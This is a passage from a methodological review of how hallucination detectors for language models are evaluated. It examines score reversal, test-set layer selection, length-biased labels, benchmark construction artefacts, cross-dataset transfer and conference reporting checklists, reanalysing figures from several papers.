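HalluScan reversed the scores of three of its six detectors after finding that they scored correct answers higher than hallucinations. One of the three, retrieval-augmented verification, checks an answer against documents it retrieves. It has the second-highest AUROC in the ranking, 0.859, for StableLM2's answers to TruthfulQA. Without the reversal, its AUROC there would be 0.141, lower than any in the published ranking.

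The paper presents the reversal as a finding and advises users to check the direction on labelled examples first. Its own correction came after the evaluation, and its AUROCs are for the same 600 answers. The correction lowered this detector's pooled AUROC to 0.454, which the paper calls below chance even after correction. Before the reversal, it must have been 0.546.

Reversing the scores turns a stated probability of 0.9 into 0.1, so the calibration figures for these detectors also depend on the reversal, although HalluScan states that it has no effect on calibration.

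Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an AUROC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA for one of their own detectors, which measures how much a model's activations vary across ten sampled completions. In a note to the table, they give the reversed score, 0.73, which equals DRIFT's. They explain that TruthfulQA's false answers are confident myths, on which the activations vary little.

HalluShift, a rival detector, scores 0.31 on HaluBench, and the text describes it as near chance. Reversing its output would give 0.69, slightly more than the four rivals that score 0.67, but the table doesn't note this. A reader who sees only the notes would conclude that the low score on TruthfulQA contains a signal and the one on HaluBench doesn't.

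The reversed figure is also of little use in practice, because someone with a new, unlabelled dataset wouldn't know which direction to use. The same activation-variance detector scores 0.82 on HaluBench and 0.78 on RAGTruth in its original direction, and reversing it would lower those scores to 0.18 and 0.22.

The "confident myths" explanation is also incomplete. The paper describes a logistic regression that converts the variances into a score. If it was trained on TruthfulQA, it should have learned that low variance goes with false answers. The split may be responsible. Each question contributes one true and one false answer, and the paper mentions balancing the split by label but not keeping each question's answers together. If the variances depend mainly on the question, a probe trained on a question's false answer will tend to classify the true answer as false too, which would push the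 AUROC below 0.5 (own inference).

### Layers and thresholds chosen with test labels

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested probes on three models and three datasets (TruthfulQA and the dialogues from HaluEval and FaithDial). They gave the models ready-made correct and hallucinated texts instead of having them write their own. They argue that most of the signal lies along one direction in the activations, the difference between the average activations for hallucinated and correct texts. If so, a simple logistic regression should do as well as more complicated probes.

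The abstract gives the logistic regression an AUROC of 0.952. This figure comes from the "oracle layer", the layer that scored highest in the evaluation itself, which a user couldn't know beforehand. The results for layers chosen by other rules are lower:

| Layer the probe reads | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best layer in the evaluation | 0.952 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Layer three quarters of the way through | 0.934 |
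| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Random layer | 0.918 |

Most of the 0.011 gap between the best and the middle layer is probably real. Even if 32 layers were equally good and had independent errors, choosing the highest score would add only about 0.007 on the smallest dataset, which has 4,135 examples. On a test set of 100 balanced answers, it could add almost 0.05 (own calculations).

The choice of layer doesn't overturn the paper's comparison with more complicated probes. Lee and colleagues tested twelve alternatives. Eleven have scores for training and testing on the same dataset, and the best of these is 0.890, below the middle layer's 0.941. The twelfth has no such score because it transfers a probe between datasets.

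The comparison with their own method, LayerMix, is much closer. LayerMix chooses five layers by cross-validation on the training data and averages their probes. Its AUROC of 0.954 beats the best single layer by 0.002. The oracle favors the single layer here, so the comparison is strict. A stricter form of cross-validation changed the estimates by up to 0.010. Lee and colleagues call that negligible, but the largest change is five times LayerMix's lead. They acknowledge that the gain is small and present the main benefit as not having to know the best layer.

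Accuracy and F1 depend on a threshold, so choosing that threshold using the test labels can also inflate both scores. For example, a detector that guesses at random on a balanced set of 100 answers will average about 56% accuracy if its maker picks the threshold that works best on those answers (own calculation).

A related problem affects HalluScan's routing system, which uses a classifier to predict how risky an answer is and then sends the answer to one of three detectors. The classifier trained on the full benchmark's results, so none of the benchmark remained unseen for a fair test. The system's AUROC of 0.634 is an average of the three detectors' pooled AUROCs, weighted by the share of answers each receives, and not a measured result. The paper calls this figure an estimate and an upper bound, but also says the system "achieves" it and compares it with self-consistency's measured AUROC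 of 0.638.

### Rivals with weak settings

A comparison can also hide a detector's weakness by giving its rival less suitable settings. Lee and colleagues tested this by rerunning several probes on instruction-tuned models with LayerMix's strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps a classifier's weights small to limit overfitting. A rival that reads the last layer improved from 0.889 to 0.921, and LayerMix's lead over it shrank from 0.071 to 0.039. Part of the remaining lead may come from the rival's choice of layer, since the last layer is a poor choice for logistic regression too.

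Another result suggests that training settings also lowered SAPLMA's score. In this paper, SAPLMA uses a small neural network and scores 0.919 on the best layer. Another small neural network scores 0.952 on the best layer, the same as logistic regression, so using a neural network isn't a disadvantage in itself. Lee and colleagues attribute SAPLMA's lower score to the signal being linear, which would leave a neural network nothing to add, but SAPLMA's setup is a more likely cause.

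Some low scores are weak evidence about how well the original detectors work. In the main table, ICR Probe, a supervised probe that tracks how activations change between layers, has an average AUROC of 0.578, which is hardly better than guessing. Someone who read only that table would miss the 0.798 listed in an appendix for an adaptation of the same idea. Lee and colleagues point out that ICR Probe's developers designed it to run while a model writes its answer, and that the results Lee and colleagues report don't call its published scores into question.

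LLM-Check, another competing detector, scores exactly 0.500 on all three datasets. A detector that guessed at random would normally score several thousandths above or below 0.500 on datasets of this size. A detector that gave every answer the same score would get exactly 0.500, so the run may have failed or the method may not suit the setup (own inference).

The two papers also disagree about SAPLMA on HaluEval:

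| | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA's AUROC on HaluEval | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Part of HaluEval | Questions | Dialogues |
| Examples | 500 | 20,000 |
| Classifier | Logistic regression | Small neural network |

The language models differ too, so the 0.39 gap doesn't prove that either paper contains a mistake. But the gap is larger than most differences between detectors in either paper, so the name "SAPLMA" is too vague for a comparison. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that they reimplemented SAPLMA and several other competing detectors. They also mention rerunning five detectors in April 2026 with corrected code, which suggests that an earlier run contained an error.

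### Failures and exceptions lost in summaries

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and they present the dataset as an unsolved problem. But in their table, PRISM scores 0.39, which they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, and the activation-variance detector scores 0.78, which they don't mention when they discuss RAGTruth.

The 0.78 matters more, because it would be the best result on RAGTruth by 0.21. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, since even with only 100 test answers the 95% interval would be about ±0.11 (own calculation). Either the detector works and the paper overlooks it, or the table contains an error. The full table in the appendix repeats the 0.78, but the row for the best result on each dataset gives 0.57 for RAGTruth. The detector is the paper's own, so there was no obvious reason to hide its success.

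The paper's tables also give conflicting scores for the same detector and dataset. On MedHallu, a medical dataset, DRIFT has an AUROC of 0.55 in the main table and 0.89 in the table of additional checks on high scores. On HaluEval, the probe trained on deliberately corrupted answers has 0.54 in the main table and 0.97 in the table of checks. A reader who takes figures from the table of checks would think both detectors succeeded, although their scores in the main table are near chance.

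Leaderboards shorten results further. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark scores, displays six AUROCs on its page for the paper by Hussain and Kantarcioglu:

| Dataset | Score on Wizwand | Treatment in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 1 | Flagged as an artefact |
| MedHallu | 1 | Flagged as an artefact |
| Legal | 97 | Flagged as an artefact |
| TruthfulQA | 0.87 | Flagged as an artefact |
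| RAGTruth | 0.78 | Contradicted by the text |
| HaluBench | 97 | Left out of the row of best results |

Wizwand displays the first four scores without the flags marking them as possibly due to the answers' wording. So a paper that cautions against such scores appears there as a source of record results. Wizwand's *MedHallu* page lists an AUROC of 1 as the best result. The site also mixes two scales, so 0.97 sometimes appears as 97.

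The best HaluBench score in Wizwand's overview is from a method that compares activations before and after the answer. According to the notes to the paper's table, this method works only when the prompt contains the answer, which would rule out HaluBench as the paper describes it. Yet the table includes a HaluBench score for the method, and an appendix marks that score as validated. The leaderboard has thus copied a score that conflicts with the paper's own table notes.

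A paper can also report a failure in its limitations section but leave it out of the abstract. Lee and colleagues tested their mean-shift direction, learned from ready-made texts, on 817 answers that a model had written itself. The AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.477, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The abstract restricts the paper's claims to ready-made pairs of texts but doesn't mention this test. Someone who wants to check a chatbot's answers would find the AUROC of 0.477 more useful than the one of 0.952.

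The paper describes another weak result as a success. Probes trained on one dataset and then adapted with 500 labelled examples from another reached an average AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The adapted probes' advantage over guessing (an AUROC of 0.5) was therefore less than half as large (own calculation), but the conclusion describes the method as allowing "robust, sample-efficient recalibration".

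### Innocent reasons for a missing score

A run may fail because of a bug, in which case publishing it as a result would mislead readers. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu first ran the Qwen3-32B model on TruthfulQA, numerical overflow in four layers produced activations that weren't valid numbers. They repeated the extraction at higher precision and obtained an AUROC of 0.671 for DRIFT. They were right to replace the failed run, and they reported that they had done so.

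Debugging can bias a comparison if developers look for bugs in their own detector only when it scores low. They have less reason to look for a bug that raises its score, because the result looks like success. They may also miss bugs that lower the score of another group's detector, because a low score there may seem to confirm that their own is better.

Some methods also can't run on some datasets. One of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's detectors needs both a correct and a hallucinated answer to every question, which RAGTruth doesn't include. Other runs require too much computation. INSIDE, a rival detector, took about six hours per dataset on the largest models, and SelfCheckGPT needs ten extra answers to every prompt. The amount of computation is a good reason to run only a few detectors on all twelve models, but it doesn't explain the choice of datasets.

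Lack of space is a weaker reason for omitting failures, because an appendix can hold a large table. Lee and colleagues list results for 75 combinations of 25 models and three datasets, including the three in which LayerMix scores below the best single layer.

A missing score therefore doesn't prove a hidden failure, but it isn't evidence of success either. Published papers alone can't show how many failed runs they omit. Researchers in language processing and machine learning have set up workshops for negative results, including *Insights from Negative Results in NLP* and *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!*, but their programmes contain only the failures that people chose to submit, so they can't show how many remain unpublished.

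## Can a carefully reported score still mislead?

A carefully reported score can still mislead. Seeds and sample sizes help readers estimate random error, which changes from run to run, but not an error that every run shares, such as a labelling rule that marks long answers as hallucinated. With that rule, a paper could report ten seeds, 5,000 examples and every failed dataset, and its AUROC could still mostly measure answer length.

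Wrong labels can cause either kind of error. Suppose that a share *a* of the answers labelled hallucinated are in fact correct, and a share *b* of those labelled correct are in fact hallucinated. If these mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 scores 0.82, and one with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74 (own calculation). Both scores are too low, but the detectors are still ranked correctly.

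Labeling errors can change how detectors rank if the errors correlate with something a detector measures. Take 1,000 answers, half of them long and half short, with hallucinations in half of each group. A faulty rule labels every long answer as hallucinated and labels the short ones correctly. A detector that measures only length has a true AUROC of 0.50, but against these labels both it and a perfect detector score 0.83, with a 95% interval of about ±0.02 (own calculations). More seeds would give the same result.

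Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, call this second case mutual bias and prove that it distorts rankings. They describe AUROC under unrelated label errors as noisy but unbiased. That is true of the order of the detectors, but the AUROC values move towards 0.5, as they also note.

### Labels that depend on length

*The Illusion of Progress* shows how large the effect can be by comparing word-overlap labels with a judge model's labels. The overlap labels use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, then combines that sequence's share of each text into an F1 score. The study labelled an answer as hallucinated if this score was below 0.3.

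In one of the study's examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The model replies with a twelve-word sentence that names Jane Austen and gives the right year, 1813. Because the reference is only "1813", the F1 score is 2/13, or 0.15, and the rule labels the correct answer as hallucinated. With a one-word reference, the rule mislabels every correct answer longer than five words (own calculation). It also makes the opposite mistake, accepting "23 episodes" when the reference is "24 episodes" because one of the two words matches.

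The study used 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD, a reading test whose passages it left out. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered them, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The models often ignored the instruction to answer briefly. On NQ-Open, with no example answers in the prompt, the overlap rule accepted 7.8% of Mistral's answers and the judge accepted 39.0%. The AUROCs for those answers, each from a single run, were:

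| Score | Overlap labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

eRank and LogDet measure how widely a model's activations spread, and Eigenscore measures how much they vary across several sampled answers. By the overlap labels, answer length beats all six detectors. By the judge's labels, semantic entropy rises from fourth among the six to first.

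*The Illusion of Progress* reports that perplexity's score fell by 45.9%, which is the drop of 0.268 divided by the lower score. Dividing by the higher score gives 31%. The paper uses both methods for Eigenscore's average fall on Mistral, which is 24.4% in one table and 19.7% in another, where the divisor is the higher score. It is more informative to compare the scores with 0.5, the score for guessing. Perplexity's advantage over guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters (own calculation).

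More seeds would not have exposed this problem. With 3,610 questions, the 95% interval around each of perplexity's two scores is about ±0.02 (own calculation), so either score alone would have looked reliable.

In the 36 comparisons without example answers in the prompt (six detectors, two models and three datasets), 28 scores fell and eight rose. Seven of the eight rises were for Llama. For example, semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832 on TriviaQA, and length-normalised entropy rose on all three datasets. The conclusion that the judge's labels expose steep drops "across all methods" is therefore too broad. The largest falls were for Mistral, whose answers the two rules labelled most differently.

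At least a third of the NQ-Open answers that the overlap rule marked as hallucinated were correct according to the judge's labels (own calculation). Random labelling errors at that rate would have moved every detector's score towards 0.5. Instead, all six detectors scored higher with the overlap labels than with the judge's, which is consistent with errors that correlate with answer length.

### How good the judge's labels are

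Three people checked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The published precision, recall and agreement all fit one set of counts (own reconstruction):

| Labelling method | Flagged as hallucinated | Of these, correct according to people | Hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 91 | 24 | 3 of 70 |
| Word overlap | 167 | 100 | 3 of 70 |

The judge therefore agreed with people on 173 of the 200 answers, and the overlap rule on 97. According to an appendix, however, the answers were chosen because the two methods disagreed on them. This can't be true of the whole sample, since these counts allow at most 130 disagreements. Even so, the sample wasn't random, so its figures don't give the judge's error rate on ordinary answers.

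The judge's 24 false flags also mean that some of its labels are wrong. If its mistakes were as common elsewhere as in this sample, and unrelated to the detector's scores, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of only about 0.71 (own calculation).

Santilli and colleagues tested seven kinds of labelling rule with eight detection methods, four models and four question datasets. Four people labelled each of 450 answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for full agreement, was 0.83 to 0.86 between any two people and 0.80 to 0.85 between a person and the prompted judge model. Between a person and ROUGE-L, it was about 0.46 with a threshold of 0.1, about 0.20 with 0.3 and zero with 0.5. Papers that name "ROUGE-L" without its threshold can therefore be using very different labels.

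The overlap labels marked longer answers wrong more often. The rank correlation between answer length and being labelled correct was −0.6 for ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and about 0 for the judge. Some detectors' scores also depend on length. One common score is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 40-token answer has a probability of 0.015.

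Probes can learn the bias from their training labels. In the same experiments, a probe trained on word-overlap labels had a correlation of −0.7 with answer length, compared with 0 for one trained on the judge's labels. Relabelling only the test set would therefore reveal the first probe's bias without removing it.

Model judges also did better than word overlap in a broader comparison. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested six sets of hallucination metrics on four datasets, with answers from 37 models. The metrics often failed to match human judgements, and GPT-4 evaluation gave the best overall results.

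But a judge can introduce a shared error of its own. If the same language model supplies both the labels and the detector's scores, its mistakes will appear in both and raise the AUROC. Santilli and colleagues point out this risk and recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

### When length is a real signal

Length can also predict hallucinations when the labels are sound. *The Illusion of Progress* gave Mistral five example answers in the prompt and scored each detection method against the judge's labels. The average length of Mistral's ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 over the three datasets. Only semantic entropy did better, with 0.732, while perplexity had 0.635.

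Whether answer length signals an error depends on the prompt. In the study, wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as right ones when the prompt asked for concise answers, but almost the same length (197.1 and 196.9) when it asked for long ones. A detector that relies on length would therefore do well on concise answers and fail on long ones, even with the same model.

Answer accuracy also fell, from 70% with the concise prompt to 60% with the long one. The study presents this as evidence that length contributes to hallucination. Another possible reason is that a longer answer makes more claims, any of which the judge can find false.

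The two studies disagree about how useful length is when a judge provides the labels. Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last among their methods. They used different models and prompts, which may explain the disagreement. A length baseline measured on one paper's data therefore can't replace one measured on another's.

### Benchmarks that reveal their labels

Even a benchmark with perfect labels can mislead if the way it was built lets a detector guess them. In May 2026, Hussain and Kantarcioglu published a test of this problem that covered 22 detection methods, six datasets and 12 models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all 22 methods on only one of the models, Llama-3.3-70B.

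By their description, four of the datasets put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. These are HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and Legal, a set of questions about court cases. A detector can then use differences between the two texts without finding any sign that the model is making a mistake. To measure this, the paper uses a text-only baseline that compares the answers' words, giving rare words more weight, and has no access to the model. Some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B were:

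| Dataset | Examples | Text-only baseline | DRIFT | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 500 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| MedHallu | 500 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | 1,634 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Legal | 499 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RAGTruth | 500 | not applicable | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| HaluBench | 500 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, DRIFT, had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, slightly below the baseline. Its AUROC fell to 0.62 when the model instead wrote its answers freely. They conclude that benchmark construction explains much of the reported progress in hallucination detection, and that most detectors do little better than guessing once that effect is removed, with DRIFT and SAPLMA as the consistent exceptions.

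The paper also tests whether DRIFT's design explains its success. DRIFT reads activations at four depths, between 60% and 85% of the way through the model, and gives a classifier the differences between them. Taking these differences didn't improve detection. A simpler version that uses the activations themselves did slightly better across the 12 models, averaging 0.883 on HaluBench and 0.718 on TruthfulQA, compared with DRIFT's 0.879 and 0.669.

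A high text-only baseline casts doubt on a detector's high score because the detector may rely on the same cue, but it doesn't show that every detector does. SAPLMA scored 0.54 on HaluEval and 0.48 on Legal, where the text-only baseline was far higher, and the baseline doesn't explain those low scores.

### How strong that evidence is

DRIFT's fall from 0.96 to 0.62 is the most direct evidence in the paper, but it comes from one detector on one dataset. The paper doesn't report an interval or the number of answers for the 0.62 score, or who or what labelled the freely written answers. Random label errors alone can't explain the fall, because even if 20% of the labels in each class were wrong, the true AUROC would be only 0.70 (own calculation).

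The rerun also changed two things at once. It removed the second answer from the prompt and replaced ChatGPT's deliberate errors with the model's own, which may be harder to detect. HaluEval supplies its correct and hallucinated answers as separate texts, so a researcher could show a model one at a time, which would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the dataset.

The paper's introduction and conclusion give a larger inflation, of up to 0.43. This matches the gap on MedHallu between DRIFT (0.548) and a combination of four detectors (0.979). If the figure comes from that gap (own inference), it compares two detectors on the same supplied answers and doesn't measure what happens when the model writes freely.

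The text-only baseline has a more basic problem. The printed formula is

score = similarity(hallucinated answer, reference answer)

The formula gives one value for each pair of answers, so the right and wrong answers to a question receive the same score. When every pair is complete, the AUROC must be exactly 0.50, because each comparison in which a hallucinated answer scores higher is matched by one in which a hallucinated answer scores lower. The formula therefore can't produce the 0.98 reported on HaluEval.

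The code may instead compare each answer separately with the reference. A correct answer identical to its reference would then score a similarity of 1, and almost any wrong answer would score lower. Because the baseline would be using the correct answers, its AUROC would be near 1 on any dataset of this kind, even one without construction artefacts. This comparison also wouldn't explain the 0.69 on TruthfulQA. A reader would need the code to know what the baseline measured.

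The paper also claims that the baseline explains 81% of the variation in detectors' AUROCs on the four datasets with supplied answers, and 8% on the other two. The baseline has only one value per dataset, so it can't explain differences between detectors on the same dataset, and on HaluEval alone their AUROCs range from 0.43 to 1.00. Across all 22 methods in the main table, differences between the four datasets account for only about 5% of the variation (own calculation). The 8% can't be checked, because RAGTruth has no baseline score and a correlation can't be calculated from HaluBench's single value.

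Hussain and Kantarcioglu also shuffled the test labels 30 times for each AUROC above 0.85 and reported the average AUROC after shuffling, which was always close to 0.50. Any fixed set of scores would give that result, even if they came from an artefact, so a detector can't fail this check.

Thirty shuffles also cannot give a p-value below 1/31, or about 0.03, even if the real AUROC beats all the shuffled ones. Correcting for 22 methods on one dataset at the usual 5% level requires a p-value below 0.0023, and so at least 439 shuffles (own calculation). The paper cites such tests for its claim that no method does significantly better than chance on RAGTruth, but its table of shuffled results includes no RAGTruth scores.

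The favourable results for DRIFT and SAPLMA depend heavily on HaluBench, which the paper treats as freely written although most of it is reference answers and altered copies of them. The text-only baseline scores about 0.50 on freely written answers in the paper's figure, but 0.77 on HaluBench in its table, where DRIFT scores 0.144 higher. That gap doesn't prove that DRIFT detects hallucinations, because activations can carry information about style and grammar that a comparison of word counts misses.

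### Low scores for rival detectors

The finding that most rival detectors fail also needs checking, because several of them are reimplementations. For example, INSIDE, which measures how much a model's activations vary across sampled answers, scored 0.50 on four of the six datasets. *The Illusion of Progress*, which lists INSIDE's score as Eigenscore, found AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for it with the judge's labels and no example answers in the prompt. The datasets and models differ, so these results don't prove the lower scores wrong.

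INSIDE may have scored 0.50 because it was designed for answers that the model writes itself (own inference). On datasets with supplied answers, the model's own samples vary by the same amount whether the supplied answer is right or wrong, so INSIDE can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The other possible reason is the sampling temperature, which an appendix to the paper by Hussain and Kantarcioglu lists as 0 for all generation. At that temperature the sampled answers would be identical, and INSIDE would give every question the same score. But the paper's own activation-variance detector also depends on varied samples, and it scored 0.82 on HaluBench, so the appendix can't be right about every run.

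*The Illusion of Progress* supports the warning about HaluEval, as it found that hallucinated texts in the benchmark also tend to be longer than correct ones. A high HaluEval score, such as styxx's 0.998, is therefore weak evidence of hallucination detection unless the report shows what simple text features achieve on the same examples. The paper's ranking of detectors is less certain than this warning.

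### A detector that recognised the task

RAGTruth consists of answers that models wrote under ordinary instructions, but combining its three tasks can still produce a misleading score. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, demonstrated this with ReDeEP. This detector estimates how far a model relied on the supplied text and how far on what it had stored in training. Its AUROCs were:

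| Model that wrote the answers | Business descriptions | Questions | Summaries | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.534 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.753 |

Every model's combined score is higher than its score on any single task. Pooling again produces this effect, because business descriptions contain far more hallucinations than the other two tasks.

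Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flags every business description and passes everything else. For Llama-2 7B, the printed results imply that 123 of 150 descriptions were hallucinated, compared with 103 of the 300 other answers. The rule therefore flags 123 of 226 hallucinated answers and passes 197 of 224 correct ones. Its AUROC is the average of the two rates:

(123/226 + 197/224) / 2 = 0.712

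This matches the published score. The two versions of ReDeEP scored 0.733 and 0.746, and SAPLMA scored 0.704. With 450 answers, the interval around 0.746 is about ±0.045 (own calculation), so the better ReDeEP version's lead over the rule could be due to chance.

The model's activations contain the information a detector needs to recognise the task and take this shortcut. The descriptions come from data in JSON, a format with labelled fields, and a simple probe distinguished those prompts from the others perfectly. ReDeEP's weak scores within each task suggest that it did take the shortcut. A logistic regression trained on activations scored higher than ReDeEP on all three tasks for Llama-2 7B, with AUROCs of 0.690 on questions, 0.656 on descriptions and 0.638 on summaries.

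Niu and colleagues reported results for each task when they introduced RAGTruth, but later papers combined the tasks, so the dataset isn't at fault.

### Detectors on unfamiliar data

A shortcut that works on one dataset will often fail on another. Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where the AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. When they trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another, the AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.59, except for a score of 0.65 for SAPLMA.

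Detectors without a trained classifier can have the same problem, because their developers still tune settings on a dataset. On Dolly, another collection of answers based on supplied texts, ReDeEP scored 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, the loss from using settings tuned on Dolly was small, from 0.754 to 0.723.

Part of the failure to transfer may come from the choice of layer. The experiment used the layer that worked best on all RAGTruth tasks together, which may be good at recognising the task. With that layer, logistic regression scored only 0.572 even when trained and tested on RAGTruth's questions, compared with 0.690 in the main results. A better layer might therefore transfer better, although the experiment gives no evidence that it would.

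Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested DRIFT on datasets other than the one it was trained on. Its best score was 0.725, when it was trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench. They cite this as transfer within one type of benchmark, although they class HaluEval's answers as supplied and HaluBench's as freely written. A more likely explanation is that HaluBench includes HaluEval's questions. Most of the other transfer scores were close to 0.50, and three were between 0.31 and 0.35.

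These results show that a high score on held-out examples from the training dataset can't establish that a detector will work elsewhere. They don't prove that no detector can transfer, because two datasets may define hallucination differently, and a detector that learned one definition correctly will then make mistakes by the other.

### Four controls to report beside the AUROC

**A length baseline** is the AUROC of answer length on the same test examples, with the training data used to choose whether longer or shorter answers are treated as more likely to be hallucinated. It takes almost no computation. If it comes close to the detector's score, the maker should also compute the detector's AUROC among answers of similar length. In the invented example with long and short answers, the length detector scores 0.50 among the short answers and the perfect detector scores 1. Among the long answers,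 the AUROC is undefined because they all have the same label, so the maker should check the labelling rule.

The maker can train a text-only baseline, a simple classifier on the words of the answers, using the same split as the detector and keeping all answers to a question on the same side of it. The classifier's input must exclude the reference answer and the model's activations. If the detector's job is to compare answers with a source, the input should also exclude the source text, because finding unsupported words is then part of real detection. The report should give the detector's lead over this baseline with an interval from a paired test, since a fixed margin such as 0.05 may be smaller than the sampling error. Where a dataset combines several tasks or answering models, a rule based only on the task or the model is a useful extra baseline.

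The report should label the answers with a second method and give the AUROC under both sets of labels, with the exact threshold or judge prompt for each. If the two AUROCs differ widely, people need to label some answers, which should be a random sample and not only cases on which the two methods disagree. If the judge agrees with people on 90% of 200 random answers, its agreement rate is known to within about four percentage points (own calculation). The judge should also be a model that the detector does not use.

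A detector's maker should test it on a dataset not used in training, and should fix its weights, layers, settings and the direction of its scores before doing so. A detector that needs some labelled examples from the new dataset can still be useful, but the report should state how many it used and give the detector's score without them. The new dataset must also have different sources from the training data. HaluBench doesn't meet this requirement for a detector trained on HaluEval or RAGTruth, because it contains examples from both.

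## What do reporting rules ask for, and what would a sufficient report contain?

Researchers who submit a detector paper to a leading conference usually have to fill in a reporting checklist, but they may answer "no" to the question about error bars. The two main checklists set no minimum number of runs or test examples, and neither requires a score for every dataset the researchers tried, though voluntary guidance asks for more. Researchers already have most of the information a sufficient report needs when their experiments end.

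### What the conferences require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist. Its *Paper Checklist Guidelines* says authors may answer "yes" on error bars if at least their main claims come with error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. They should also state what the bars capture (the data split or the starting weights, for example), how they calculated them, what they assumed, and whether each bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. The bare "± 0.080" that the maker of styxx published for DROP does not follow this advice. NeurIPS also warns against symmetric bars that extend beyond the possible range. A bar of two standard deviations around styxx's 0.994 ± 0.006 would reach 1.006, above the maximum score of 1.

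If authors haven't verified that their errors are normally distributed, NeurIPS prefers them to report a "2-sigma error bar" rather than claim a 96% confidence interval. This is sensible, but the bars are still too narrow when there are few runs. With three runs, a bar of two standard errors covers the true average only about 82% of the time, even if the errors are normal (own calculation).

The guidelines are less detailed on sample size and failures. Authors should specify their data splits and discuss in the limitations section whether they tested on only a few datasets or with few runs. No item directly covers the number of test examples or the class balance. Authors should also disclose whether the project used more computing than the published experiments, for instance on failed experiments left out of the paper. Readers may therefore learn how much computing the failed experiments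 used but not what failed.

Authors may answer "no" if they justify it. One justification NeurIPS gives as an example, which it already accepted in 2021, is that error bars would take too much computing. Reviewers and chairs see the answers, but NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) lets reviewers decide whether to use the checklist and doesn't require them to read supplementary material, so they can miss a failed dataset that appears only there.

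Authors can also submit a paper whose main contribution is a negative result. This option won't reveal many detector failures, because NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) tell reviewers to expect a surprising result supported by deeper analysis, not just an experiment that didn't work as hoped. An AUC of 0.42 on one dataset would rarely qualify, so it belongs in the results table of the paper that introduces the detector.

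The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, whose *Responsible NLP Research checklist* is stricter on sample size. Authors should give the number of examples in every split, even for familiar datasets, because a small difference may be significant on a large test set but not on a small one. They should also state whether a result is a single run, an average or the best of several seeds.

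This checklist also comes closest to a rule about failures. Authors who searched for good settings should report the results of all those experiments, including those they stopped early or that didn't lead to the best score. For a probe, that would cover the layers and learning rates that worked badly, but not a dataset on which the finished probe failed.

ACL Rolling Review rejects submissions whose checklist answers systematically fail to point to the relevant section or give a reason. Misleading answers can also lead to rejection, but a justified "no" is not grounds for rejection here either. Since EMNLP 2025, the organisers have published the completed checklist as an appendix to each accepted paper, as ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced, so any reader can now also check the answers against the paper.

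Neither conference's instructions provide for a later audit of the answers. The closest thing to an audit is *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), which studied authors' responses to an earlier checklist. That checklist covered summary statistics such as means and error bars, the number of examples, the splits and any excluded data. But the responses are authors' own descriptions of their papers, so finding out how many papers contained what their authors reported would require checking the papers themselves.

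The conference rules also don't cover package pages such as styxx's, company announcements or preprints that their authors never submit to a conference. These are common places to find an AUC for a detector that readers can install.

### Voluntary guidance

Miller gives the most practical advice on layout. He suggests printing the number of questions beside each score and the standard error in parentheses beneath it. If the questions come in groups, the table should also give the number of groups. To compare two models, he adds a second table with the difference between their scores, the standard error and interval for that difference, and the correlation between the scores.

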